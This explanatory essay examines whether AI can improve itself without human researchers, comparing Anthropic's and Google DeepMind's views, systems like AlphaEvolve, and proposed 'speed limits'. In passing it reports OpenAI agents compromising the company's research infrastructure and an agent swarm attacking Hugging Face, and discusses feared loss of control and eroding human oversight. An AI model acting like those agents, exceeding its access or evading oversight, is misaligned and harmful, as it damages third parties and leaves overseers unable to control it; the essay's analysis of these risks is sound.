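# Can AI improve itself without human researchers? The arguments, the evidence and the views of lab leaders

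## What it means for the loop to close

In recursive self-improvement (RSI), artificial intelligence helps build better AI, which is then better at building its successor. The leading AI companies already give their models much of the programming and experimentation involved in developing new models, while people set the goals and decide what to release. Nobody has yet shown that this work can continue from one generation of models to the next without human researchers. Lab leaders and their critics disagree about whether it can, and about whether progress would then accelerate.

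In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that outdoes any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, and Good inferred that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) makes explicit Good's implicit point that the designing repeats, with a first AI creating a second, which creates a third. The "self" in "self-improvement" is a little misleading, because the term covers a program that builds an entirely new system as well as one that rewrites its own files. Building a new system is closer to what AI companies have in mind. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on the path from human-level to superhuman AI, uses "self" to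 mean only that the process refers back to itself.

The loop closes when AI does every research step, from choosing the question to accepting the result, over successive generations. How much work that involves depends on what goes into making a single model.

### One generation, step by step

A person can take part in a step by doing the work, directing it (saying what it is for), checking the results, or authorising the next step. So far, AI has mostly taken over doing the work.

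Work on a new model starts with deciding which problems to pursue, which projects to continue, and where to put staff and compute (the computing power used for experiments and training). *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), an attempt by the research organisation Epoch AI to list the tasks that make up AI research, puts this phase first and labels it "Decide". People's role in this phase is almost entirely to direct the work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company uses its own models, people still set the research priorities. High-level planning is a very small share of the output of the company's coding agents (AI systems that write and run code over many steps).

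The next step is proposing experiments, where a person's role can shrink from coming up with ideas to choosing among them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, the field's standard tests. In some cases the systems beat human experts. Predicting which idea will do better is still a narrower skill than coming up with an idea worth comparing.

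Then a person or an AI has to write the code and assemble the data. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes engineers who now direct and review code instead of typing it themselves. As a result, human review has become a new bottleneck at the company. Anthropic also has a Claude model read proposed changes before they enter the codebase, so AI now does some of the checking too.

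Running a small experiment can be as simple as starting the program. A large one has to run across many machines while someone watches for signs of failure. Interpreting the result is harder to hand over to AI, because it involves deciding whether to trust the result and whether the approach is a dead end. This takes research judgement (often called "research taste"), the ability to choose worthwhile problems and experiments and to tell when an approach has failed. Anthropic considers this a human advantage for now.

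Ideas that survive go into the main training run, usually called pre-training, in which the model learns from a very large body of data. The run uses a lot of compute, so people authorise it before it starts. They also manage it while it runs, which Chan and colleagues describe as tricky work that relies on rules of thumb and on-the-fly interventions. AI could help troubleshoot, but data on how well it does so remain limited.

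Further training, or post-training, turns the raw model into a useful one. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring signal rewards the better attempts. People may direct this stage by choosing the tasks and defining what counts as a good attempt. Epoch AI warns that "pre-training plus post-training" oversimplifies what labs do. It rejected that division as a way to sort research tasks, partly because jobs such as writing experiment code recur at every stage.

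Testing covers both what the model can do and whether it is safe. This stage of the cycle depends on an evaluator, which is whatever decides that one version is better than another. The evaluator can be a test, a benchmark, another model or a person. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey published in July, includes the evaluator in its definition of self-improvement because "better" has no meaning without one. A person may write the tests, mark the answers, or only review a model's marking.

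The last step is authorising, the decision to go on. At OpenAI, people decide whether to scale a system up, pause it or deploy it. This step differs in kind from the others because the next generation could be technically ready and still need authorisation.

OpenAI notes that a failure at any part of the process can constrain the whole loop, so automating most of the cycle is a much smaller achievement than automating all of it. Epoch AI rates the automation of each task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI works end to end with little or no human involvement). At level 4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level request, but a person still supervises, corrects the course and approves the output. A lab could therefore reach level 4 on every task without closing the loop. However, closing the loop might not require level 5 on every task. Epoch AI gives the example of a memo summarising key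 results, which AI systems doing the research might not have to write if they could share their findings in other ways.

### Four claims that people run together

Arguments about RSI often slide between four claims:

1. AI does much of the work of building the next AI.
2. AI does all of it, so the loop is closed.
3. The closed loop speeds itself up, because each generation is a better researcher than the one before.
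4. The speed-up runs away: the pace keeps rising, generation after generation. This is the intelligence explosion.

Each can be true while the next is false.

AI can do much of the work without doing all of it, and this is roughly where the field stands. In *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, a September 2026 Associated Press report published in the Los Angeles Times, the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun points out that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. This arrangement could last, and in one future Anthropic sketches, AI development is substantially automated while humans still set directions and judge results. Progress would be faster, but the time humans take would limit it, as described by Amdahl's law in computing. If direction and review take up a tenth of the time, automating everything else can make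 the cycle at most ten times faster.

A loop can also close without speeding up. The nearest published case is a system called A-Evolve-Training, which ran the post-training of a model with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Chen and colleagues report that the system proposed changes to the data and the training recipe, launched the runs, read the evaluations and decided what to keep, for four rounds over several weeks with no human in the loop. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard where the best human entry had 0.87, and placed eighth of roughly 4,000. That is an impressive result for the quality of the model, but it doesn't show that the loop is speeding up, because a better trained model does not by itself make the system that trains it a better researcher. People had also set the objective and the range of things the system could try.

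Other closed loops stop making progress. In the Mirror Loop study, which the same survey covers, models from three providers criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds with no outside feedback. The amount of new information per round fell by 55 percent, and the models ended up rewording what they already had. A single verification step at the third round got them producing new information again. The parallel with AI research is loose because these models were revising text, not building successors, but the study does show that a loop without people won't necessarily make progress.

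Each generation of AI can speed up the next without progress accelerating indefinitely. Suppose, for illustration, that one generation takes ten months: six of research, and four of training and hardware work that AI cannot shorten. If each generation brings the same gain in capability and halves the research time of the next, the cycle takes ten months, then seven, then five and a half, and never drops below four, so the pace of progress levels off. Whether real constraints look like this is disputed, but even Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who expects fast progress, named chips, chip manufacture and training time as parts of the loop that AI may not be able to speed up, in *The Day After AGI* (2026), a session at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos.

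Chen and colleagues make the same distinction in theoretical terms, separating "recursively" self-improving systems from "unboundedly" self-improving ones. They cite a formal result showing that, under its modelling assumptions, a system cannot make a qualitative jump in capability through internal revision alone. The result applies only to a limited extent to real labs, because they feed new data and compute into each generation.

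The loop can accelerate before it closes, while humans are still part of it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats RSI as a property of a whole research system, which may include human researchers, their laboratories and their hardware. On this account, the system passes from ordinary acceleration to self-amplifying growth when it crosses a stability boundary, which is not tied to any particular level of intelligence. Epoch AI likewise allows that an intelligence explosion could, on some definitions, begin well before full automation. Full automation may therefore be the wrong event to watch for if the concern is speed.

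### Closed in capability, open to a veto

The loop could close in capability, meaning that no research step needs a person, while people still restrict what AI is permitted to do. For example, a company could refuse to start a new generation until someone had approved it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists several possible restrictions, including careful monitoring, monthly limits on capability growth, and compulsory pauses at set levels. Anthropic's picture of full RSI still includes people, who work mostly on oversight and verification of a "virtual lab" that AI systems run.

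OpenAI used this kind of authority in the summer of 2026. On July 20, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service that its training depended on and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. On August 7, it confined its Astra model to higher-security environments after preliminary evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, compute for Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 percent in the workloads OpenAI analysed, but increased work on other models offset about 85 percent of that drop.

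A lab that depends on its researchers' judgement cannot remove them from the cycle without losing something. But if its staff only grant permission, the lab would go faster without them, and a competitor close behind would make removing them tempting.

People also need to understand the research to use a veto well. Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. They distinguish the capacity for oversight from the oversight that happens, because a company may skip checks that take time or money. Automation can make oversight easier in some ways and harder in others. AI systems leave extensive logs, which makes their work easier to audit than a person's. But their results may be harder to follow, and researchers who no longer handle the code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot a mistake. An official who approves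 a training run based on a summary that nobody can verify still has a veto, but little basis for deciding when to use it.

### A map of self-improving systems

Chen and colleagues collected 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and sorted them by two questions, one of which is what the system improves. In 393 papers, the system improves its behaviour while in use, for instance by revising its answers or rewriting the prompts, tools and memory around the model. In 340, it improves the model itself through training on data or rewards that the model generates. Another 318 papers deal with improving the evaluator, and 139 with improving the process of AI research. The remaining 60 cover theory, limits and safety.

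The other question is how much people are still involved. A human "in the loop" reviews each change. A human "on the loop" audits the outcomes and controls deployment, while an automatic signal, such as the results of a test suite, identifies improvements. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements without human review.

Nearly all the surveyed work falls in the middle category, which Chen and colleagues call bounded self-refinement because the system improves against a fixed outside standard. Open-ended RSI would also change the standard. They worry most about the cell of the map where a closed loop rewrites its own definition of "better".

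The survey is good evidence of what researchers publish but weaker evidence of what the leading labs do. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can see industrial practice only through publications, and companies are least likely to describe their most advanced loops. The sorting is also rough, because it relied mostly on keyword rules and a single annotator made the corrections.

On this map, "closed" refers to who validates a change, and both questions take the system's objective as given. A system can therefore count as closed even if people choose what it works on. That is why A-Evolve-Training comes so near the far end of the scale. If closure also includes choosing what to work on, A-Evolve-Training is still some way from it.

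### Different meanings of the same words

The phrase "closing the loop" has an even looser use. When the World Economic Forum released the Davos session as a podcast, its AI safety lead, Benjamin Larsen, told listeners that it meant the move from systems that only generate outputs to systems that act, observe the results and adapt. An agent closes the loop in this sense if it books a train, notices that the date is wrong and corrects the booking. In the session itself, Amodei was instead describing models that write code and do AI research to produce the next model, and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, wondered whether that loop can close "without a human in the loop". A listener who applied Larsen's definition to the session could easily conclude that the loop had already closed.

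"Recursive self-improvement" (RSI) also has no agreed meaning. The Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times found that some leading companies apply the term whenever AI feeds back into improving models, while others reserve it for AI that improves models fully autonomously. Anthropic uses the stricter definition, an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and says it has not reached that point. *From AGI to ASI* requires only that AI facilitates its own research and development, and treats full autonomy as a circumstance that makes an explosive outcome more likely. Elon Musk said in March 2026 that each new model from his company xAI "is built by the one before it", but that the process was not yet fully automated. OpenAI writes of "progress toward RSI" and, separately, of "full RSI", and defines neither.

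OpenAI says it has reached an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, and it aims for an automated "researcher" by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes the researcher as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. OpenAI itself describes the researcher as working under human supervision, so the company could meet its 2028 target without closing the loop.

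## The view that the loop will close within a few years: Dario Amodei and Anthropic

Dario Amodei expects AI to become able to build its own successors within a few years. His case starts from programming: models are already good at writing code, and building AI takes a great deal of it, so each model can help produce the next one sooner. He made versions of this case in one public conversation and four essays during 2026. By the end of the year, he was asking Congress to prevent that outcome.

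### Davos, January 2026

At the Davos session, the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, reminded Amodei that a year earlier he had predicted that in 2026 or 2027 there would be a model that could do everything a human can, at the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields. Amodei replied that he didn't expect the prediction to be "that far off". His reason was that models good at coding and AI research would help produce the next generation of models and so "create a loop that would increase the speed of model development".

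According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Amodei said that some Anthropic engineers had stopped writing code and now edited what the model wrote. He then said "I don't know, we might be six to 12 months away" from the model doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers "do end to end". Reworded versions of this estimate circulate, and the transcript itself may contain errors because speech-recognition software produced it.

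The famous number comes with two hedges and concerns software engineering, which is only part of the work of building a model. Amodei treated closing the loop as a further step with a less definite date. He said that once models could do the engineering, the question was how fast the loop would close, given the limits of chips and training time. He could easily see this taking a few years, but said it was "very hard for me to see how it could take longer than that". He guessed it would go faster than people imagine.

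"A few years" is therefore his upper limit. On stage he gave little evidence for it, mostly the change in how his own engineers worked. Amodei thought AI better than humans at everything might arrive in one to two years, "maybe a little longer", while Demis Hassabis spoke of five to ten. Amodei attributed the difference to "how fast you close the loop on coding". When asked what would have changed by the time they next met, he said the biggest thing to watch was AI systems building AI systems.

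He also said he would prefer Hassabis's slower timeline. When Minton Beddoes suggested that he could slow down, he answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. He said that if the United States stopped selling chips to those adversaries, the remaining competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident the two of them could work that out.

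*The Adolescence of Technology*, which Amodei published the following week, is mainly about risks. Its forecasts concern "powerful AI", which he defines as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including programming and mathematics, and has every interface available to a person working remotely. According to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*, he thought such a system was perhaps two years away. Powerful AI is not the same as a closed loop, but it could presumably do most of an AI researcher's work, so it would be odd to expect the loop to close many years after powerful AI arrives.

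His dates have been fairly stable since. In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws (the observed tendency of AI to become more capable as computing power grows) held for "only a year or two longer". That moves the late end of his range from early 2028 to mid-2028, well within the "little longer" he had allowed for in Davos. He also proposed requiring qualified outsiders to test whether the most powerful models can automate AI research, because this could accelerate the other dangers on his list: cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

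### The argument in *When AI builds itself*

Amodei's essays mostly assert that the loop is tightening. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, argue for it in *When AI builds itself*, which the company published in June. They address what they call a natural objection, which is that humans still choose which problems to work on and that this choice matters most.

They first reply that paradigm-shifting ideas, such as the Transformer (the network design behind today's leading models), arrive years apart. In between, they say, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If most progress comes from such work, AI could drive most progress without having paradigm-shifting ideas of its own.

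They say Claude now excels at this workflow. They cite Edison's line that genius is 1 percent inspiration and 99 percent perspiration, and say the perspiration is becoming automated. They argue that research progress at scale depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how fast researchers can run experiments, how many they can run at once and how soon they see the results.

This is a reasonable description of the last decade, but the rare ideas still matter. Years of incremental work produced progress because researchers had the Transformer to improve. Automating that work might exhaust the current design sooner, and researchers would then need a new one. And if resources determine progress, automated researchers will also have to wait for compute.

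Favaro and Clark concede that it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods and architectures can produce research judgement. But models also used to fail at explaining jokes, reasoning about what other people believe and solving linguistic riddles, and then got good at all three. Judgement might be another such skill, and Anthropic's early tests of it, which Favaro and Clark call narrow, show improvement.

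The precedents are a good answer to the claim that AI will never have research judgement, but they are much less useful for predicting when it will. A person can tell within seconds whether a model has explained a joke. Finding out whether a research direction was worth pursuing may take months and a lot of compute, so there is less feedback to learn from.

Favaro and Clark then argue that their conclusion mostly holds even if Claude never develops the judgement to set the direction of research. Setting direction makes up a single-digit percentage of the work, so if people spend most of their time on it while Claude does the rest, each researcher directs far more work than before. They say this "conservative reading" still implies "compounding acceleration".

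Handing AI everything except setting the direction of research gives each researcher a one-time gain in productivity. The gains compound only if each new generation of models lets a researcher steer more work than the last one did, and Amdahl's law limits how long that can continue if the human share of the work doesn't shrink. More importantly, the loop is still open as long as people steer. This part of the argument therefore supports faster progress with humans involved. Closing the loop depends almost entirely on the much less certain claim that models can learn judgement.

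### Three futures, and the odds

Favaro and Clark seem to see it this way too, because full closure is not the future they call likely. They describe three.

In one future, the trend stalls. Exponential curves turn out to be S-curves, either because judgement can't come from more data and compute or because chips, electricity or data connections run short. They include it "for completeness" and don't think it likely, since every capability they can measure has followed the same curve and they haven't seen it flatten.

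In another possible future, work is largely automated but people still set directions, and a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. They think the evidence points to this future.

In the last scenario, AI becomes capable of full RSI. The pace of progress then depends on compute, or on how quickly AI finds more efficient methods. Favaro and Clark call this plausible if technical trends continue and AI also acquires the kind of ingenuity behind transformative ideas. They are least certain about what would happen to alignment, or whether the models do what their developers intend. Capable models might find solutions that people have missed, or be wise enough to stop. Or today's rare misbehaviour could become more frequent and harder to understand as models build their successors, until people lose control. Even with full RSI, they expect much of ordinary life to move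 at its old speed, because even the most intelligent AI could not learn in a week what a drug does over decades.

Clark's own odds are higher than the essay might suggest. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that he gave about a 30 percent chance by 2027, and roughly 60 percent by the end of 2028, to an AI building its successor with no human involvement. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) is a podcast for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with an interest in AI risk. In it, Rodriguez said that an Anthropic co-founder, whom she didn't name, thought AI could be improving itself with no humans involved as soon as 2027. The co-founder's forecast needn't be newer or bolder than Clark's, because a 30 percent chance by 2027 also means that it could happen by then.

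In June, Favaro and Clark wrote that they expected Anthropic to slow down or temporarily pause AI development if other developers at or near the frontier did so too, in a way that everyone could verify. Several well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and agree in advance on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Verification is harder than it was for nuclear missiles, because a training run is much easier to hide than a silo and whoever cheats could take the lead. Favaro and Clark acknowledged that one lab could pause alone immediately, but thought this would mostly change who was in front.

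A promise with so many conditions invites cynicism. In *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches commentary hostile to Anthropic, a software developer recalls dismissing the promise at the time as "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will".

### From forecast to speed limit

By September, Amodei had decided that waiting for others was not enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, "driven primarily by AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI". He called this recursive self-improvement and said it was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic.

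Three months earlier, Anthropic had written of recursive self-improvement that "we are not there yet". The two statements differ mostly in their definitions. Anthropic's June definition required full autonomy, while in September Amodei used the term for any substantial feedback from one generation of AI to the next. His new factual claim was that this feedback had become strong enough to notice. He wrote that it could outpace people's ability to understand and control AI, and "must be pursued very carefully, if at all".

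His other reason was the July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months using a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He believed there was now plenty to study, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

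Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on standards and pace, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. In the essay, he also raised a possible "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement as a subject for international talks (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*).

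On November 30, Amodei turned that passing idea into a legislative proposal. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) listed "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" among five principles for a law on frontier AI. He wrote that models could not yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding, but might be "capable of it in the near future" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*). Letting a model do so with no human involvement would be "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do", according to extracts in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

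Under the speed limit, a company that trains a new frontier model would have to wait before using it to make future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to set the wait at 60 to 90 days and let a qualified agency extend it. He compares the limit to the control rods in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait that exempts safety work, and has put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

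A mandatory wait would set a minimum length for each generation, just as hardware and training time do. Amodei says the wait is meant to keep people involved, but it is less clear that it would. Researchers would have time to study a model, but if they learned nothing useful by day 90, the model could still build its successor without them.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was scornful of the 14 days. He had already compared Amodei's September plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50. After reading the sequel, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he should have said 85 instead of 50. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that the dangerous period would last six more generations of Claude. At 14 days per generation, Anthropic's rule would add twelve weeks to it.

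Amodei still rejects a full stop to AI development. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might get there first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, objected in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei never explains why he holds that belief or how he would find out in time that it was wrong. This gap matters more than the number of days, because if full RSI really is near, a promise to stop depends on the company's ability to notice that it should.

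### How the prediction has held up

The six-to-twelve-month window from Davos opened in July 2026 and closes in January 2027, so the prediction about software engineers is nearly due.

Amodei was right, and early, about AI writing code. By May, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged. But he said "end to end", and an engineer also has to decide what to build and check that it works. Favaro and Clark reported in June that people still set the goals and reviewed the code, and that Claude remained well behind people at choosing goals in both engineering and research. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded without correction in 76 percent of sessions, as judged by another copy of Claude, up 50 percentage points in six months. In the remaining sessions, about one in four, a person had to step in or the task failed.

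It is therefore arguable that AI does "most" of the engineers' job at Anthropic, but "all" looks wrong unless something changes by January. Amodei also didn't say whose engineers he meant. His own company is about the most favourable place to test the claim, because it has early access to its own models and a staff eager to use them.

The prediction about the loop has years left to run, but one can already check whether progress is speeding up in the way Amodei's mechanism implies. In November METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a study of Anthropic based on extensive access to the company. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a post by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, quotes its main finding, that as of October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Some news reports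 attributed this to AI's help, but the quoted sentence gives no cause, and sceptics pointed out that Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing even faster than its models' capabilities. One would expect this finding if Amodei were right, but a company that was simply buying a lot more chips might produce the same result.

### What Anthropic gains and loses by saying so

By November 2025, some in Silicon Valley were calling Amodei an alarmist who overhyped AI's risks to boost Anthropic's reputation and business, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. He answered that people could already verify some of what he said, and that the rest would depend on the future.

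Anthropic has a commercial motive to promote this view. In Davos, Amodei said that more capable models bring in exponentially more revenue, and that Anthropic's revenue had grown roughly tenfold a year, to about $10 billion in 2025. Investors who believe this, and who expect Claude to soon speed up the development of better Claude models, have a good reason to buy the company's shares. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, and Amodei published the second pacing essay eleven days later. The shares rose by about 7 percent on the morning of the essay's publication. Tech Trenches concedes that this proves little, because index funds had to buy the stock that day.

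A reputation for caution also helps with hiring. Amodei writes that many recruits joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Regulation could also help Anthropic. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued in response to the November essay that rules aimed at labs with many lawyers let the incumbents write the rules and shut everyone else out.

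But Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. In its share prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost it revenue. Singh reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September, warning that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

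Outsiders can't easily judge how large the sacrifice was, because only Anthropic knew the training run's original start date and only it will decide when the work is good enough for the run to begin. Meanwhile, Tech Trenches points out, the company released new models in September and November.

Anthropic's prospectus is better evidence of what the company believes than any essay, because a false statement in it carries legal risk. According to Hyperdimensional, an amended version disclosed that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". But companies generally get into more trouble for leaving a risk out of a prospectus than for listing one that never arrives, so writing "may imminently" carries little legal risk.

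To Vima quotes Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, as finding "some marketing" and "a lot of very sincere beliefs" in the June essay. That seems about right on motive, but sincere people can still be wrong about dates. The commercial interest does the most harm where it limits what others can check. The sceptics complained about METR's study partly because Anthropic had redacted so much of the data from the public version.

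## The view that full closure is unproven: Demis Hassabis and Google DeepMind

When Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, shared the Davos stage with Amodei in January 2026, he was much less sure than Amodei that the loop would close. He said it "remains to be seen" whether it could do so without a human in it. But he thought it was possible, called the loop something "we're all working on", and accepted that closing it could speed things up.

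Hassabis's lab has long built AI that improves without human teachers. In 2017, its AlphaZero programs learned chess and Go by playing against themselves. Hassabis doesn't think that success carries over easily to the real world, because a game has fixed rules and a clear winner. "The real world is way messier, way more complicated than the game," he told Axios (2026) during Davos week.

### The reasons he gave

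Hassabis gave his reasons in scattered remarks, according to the World Economic Forum transcript. Some are about AI research and others are about science in general. The distinction matters because an AI doesn't need to be good at chemistry to build its successor.

His first point was that coding and mathematics are easier to automate, partly because people or machines can verify the output. Hassabis said he could "definitely see that working" in those areas. This mostly counts in favour of closure, since so much of AI research is code. But a program can run perfectly and still implement a bad research idea. Ordinary software tests cannot show whether a new training method will help a much larger model.

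The natural sciences are harder, Hassabis said, because you may have to run an experiment to find out whether the compound you have made or your prediction about physics is correct, and that takes time. This is a good reason to expect AI to transform medicine more slowly than software. It has little bearing on whether AI can build better AI, because AI experiments run on computers and don't require growing cells or synthesising compounds. The largest ones are still slow and expensive, so his point applies to AI research in a weaker form.

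He then said that current systems could not come up with the question, theory or hypothesis themselves, as opposed to solving problems others had posed. He called that ability "the highest level of scientific creativity" and thought that "one or two missing ingredients" might stand in the way. The limitation applies to AI research as well as to science at large, and it is his most important reason for doubting closure, because work on a new model starts with somebody deciding what to try.

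It is less clear how much creativity the loop needs. Hassabis seemed to have in mind something like a new theory in physics, but much AI research needs only a sensible next experiment. If Anthropic's Favaro and Clark are right that incremental work drives most progress, the loop could close with much less creativity than Hassabis described.

Hassabis also pointed to hardware. He includes robotics in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks. With robots included, he said, "you've got hardware in the loop", which may limit how fast self-improving systems can work. This is a claim about speed, and it depends on the kind of AI being built. An AI that designs language models in a data centre doesn't need robots, although it does need chips, as Amodei had already mentioned.

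Hassabis also suggested that in messier domains, where nobody can check an answer quickly, "you may need AGI itself" before the loop can close. This would reverse Amodei's order of events, in which AI gets good at coding and research first. Researchers would have to reach AGI without a closed loop in those domains. Hassabis never said whether AI research is one of them, though his argument about closure largely depends on the answer.

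At the end of the session he named some problems researchers would need to solve "if self-improvement doesn't sort of deliver the goods on its own". These are more a fallback than a reason to doubt self-improvement. They include world models, which learn to predict how an environment behaves, and continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after training ends.

Hassabis told Axios that Google was already exploring whether models can "continue to learn out in the wild". Axios presented this as part of recursive self-improvement, though a model can get better at its job through experience without getting better at making models. Continual learning might still help to close the loop, since an automated researcher would be much more useful if it remembered why earlier experiments failed.

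### Where he and Amodei differ

The two men agreed on more than the billing suggested. They thought that coding would be among the first tasks to be automated, and both named physical bottlenecks that AI couldn't overcome through intelligence alone. Both named AI systems building AI systems as something to watch over the following year. Both would have preferred more time, and Hassabis thought that the technical safety problem was "very tractable" if researchers had the time and space to work on it.

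They differed on how confident one could be. Amodei found it very hard to see how closing the loop could take longer than a few years. Hassabis called full closure "an unknown" and put no date on it. He was more specific about AGI. When Minton Beddoes reminded him that a year earlier he had given a 50 percent chance of a system with all of a human's cognitive capabilities by the end of the decade, he said he was on about the same timeline.

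Amodei's and Hassabis's timelines may differ partly because of their definitions. Amodei's "powerful AI" needs only the interfaces that a person working remotely would have, so it can arrive without any progress in robotics. Hassabis's definition requires working robots and the ability to pose new scientific questions. They could therefore give dates years apart even if they agreed about everything happening in the labs today.

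Amodei attributes the gap between himself and Hassabis to the speed of closing the loop on coding. That doesn't seem quite right, because Hassabis had already granted that coding could work. He doubts that success in a field with quick answers will carry over to the parts of research without them. If so, further news about how much code Claude writes shouldn't change his view much. A model that repeatedly chose research directions that turned out to be worth the compute would be stronger evidence.

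### AlphaEvolve: a loop with a person at each end

Google DeepMind had built a partial loop of its own by 2025. In AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues described that year, language models rewrite programs and an automatic evaluator scores the results.

It works roughly like this:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that the system may change, and writes an evaluator that turns each program's performance into a score.
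2. AlphaEvolve picks some earlier programs from its database and puts them into a prompt, together with their scores.
3. Gemini models propose changes to the code. A faster model produces many ideas, and a stronger one produces fewer but better ones.
4. The evaluator runs each new program and scores it.
5. The promising programs go into the database, where they become material for the next round.

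Steps 2 to 5 can repeat many times without human help. The method resembles breeding, except that a language model trained on a lot of code makes the mutations. As a result, far fewer of them are useless.

*From AGI to ASI* credits AlphaEvolve with faster matrix-multiplication algorithms and with improvements to chip circuits in production. Novikov and colleagues also reported that it found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovered on average 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources. It also sped up one of the basic calculations in Gemini's training by 23 percent, which cut total training time by 1 percent.

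That last result is literally recursive, since Gemini models found a way to train Gemini models faster. The gain is small, saving one day on a 100-day training run. The time saved for engineers may matter more, because optimising such a calculation used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. But a 1 percent saving does not make the next Gemini noticeably better at finding further savings, which a self-sustaining loop would require.

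AlphaEvolve fits Hassabis's account well. It succeeds where a computer can score answers automatically, and it depends on a person to choose the problem and define what counts as a better solution. A person also decides whether to use the result. To extend the loop, an AI would have to do those jobs too. The argument against Hassabis's view is that models have become much more capable since 2025, so AlphaEvolve's limits are poor evidence of what a newer system could do with the same freedom.

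### Why the process might lose force

Self-improvement could also slow down after the loop closes. *From AGI to ASI*, which appeared in June 2026, examines this possibility in more detail than Hassabis did in Davos. All fourteen of its authors list Google DeepMind as an affiliation, although one has since moved to a university and two others also hold university posts. They include Shane Legg, a co-founder of the lab, but not Hassabis.

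The paper's baseline is fast growth that doesn't depend on AI doing any research. Computing power per dollar has grown by about 1.5 times a year, and spending on hardware by about 2.5 times. Algorithms have become about three times more efficient each year, so the same result takes a third of the computation. Multiplied together, these increase what the paper calls effective compute by about 11 times a year, a figure it rounds down to 10. At that rate, effective compute would grow ten billion times in ten years.

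Automated research would affect algorithms most directly. The paper notes that past efficiency gains came largely from many small changes, and that breakthroughs such as the Transformer contributed less. This account, from a rival lab, supports Anthropic's view of how research progresses.

Recursive self-improvement could then turn exponential growth into hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself rises as the quantity grows. If capability doubled in a year, then in six months, then in three, and so on, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into two years. Nothing physical can do that. The paper describes sustained hyperbolic growth as a strong assumption and expects frictions to slow growth long before then, producing an S-shaped curve. It leaves open where the curve would bend, because the automation of AI research "has only just begun".

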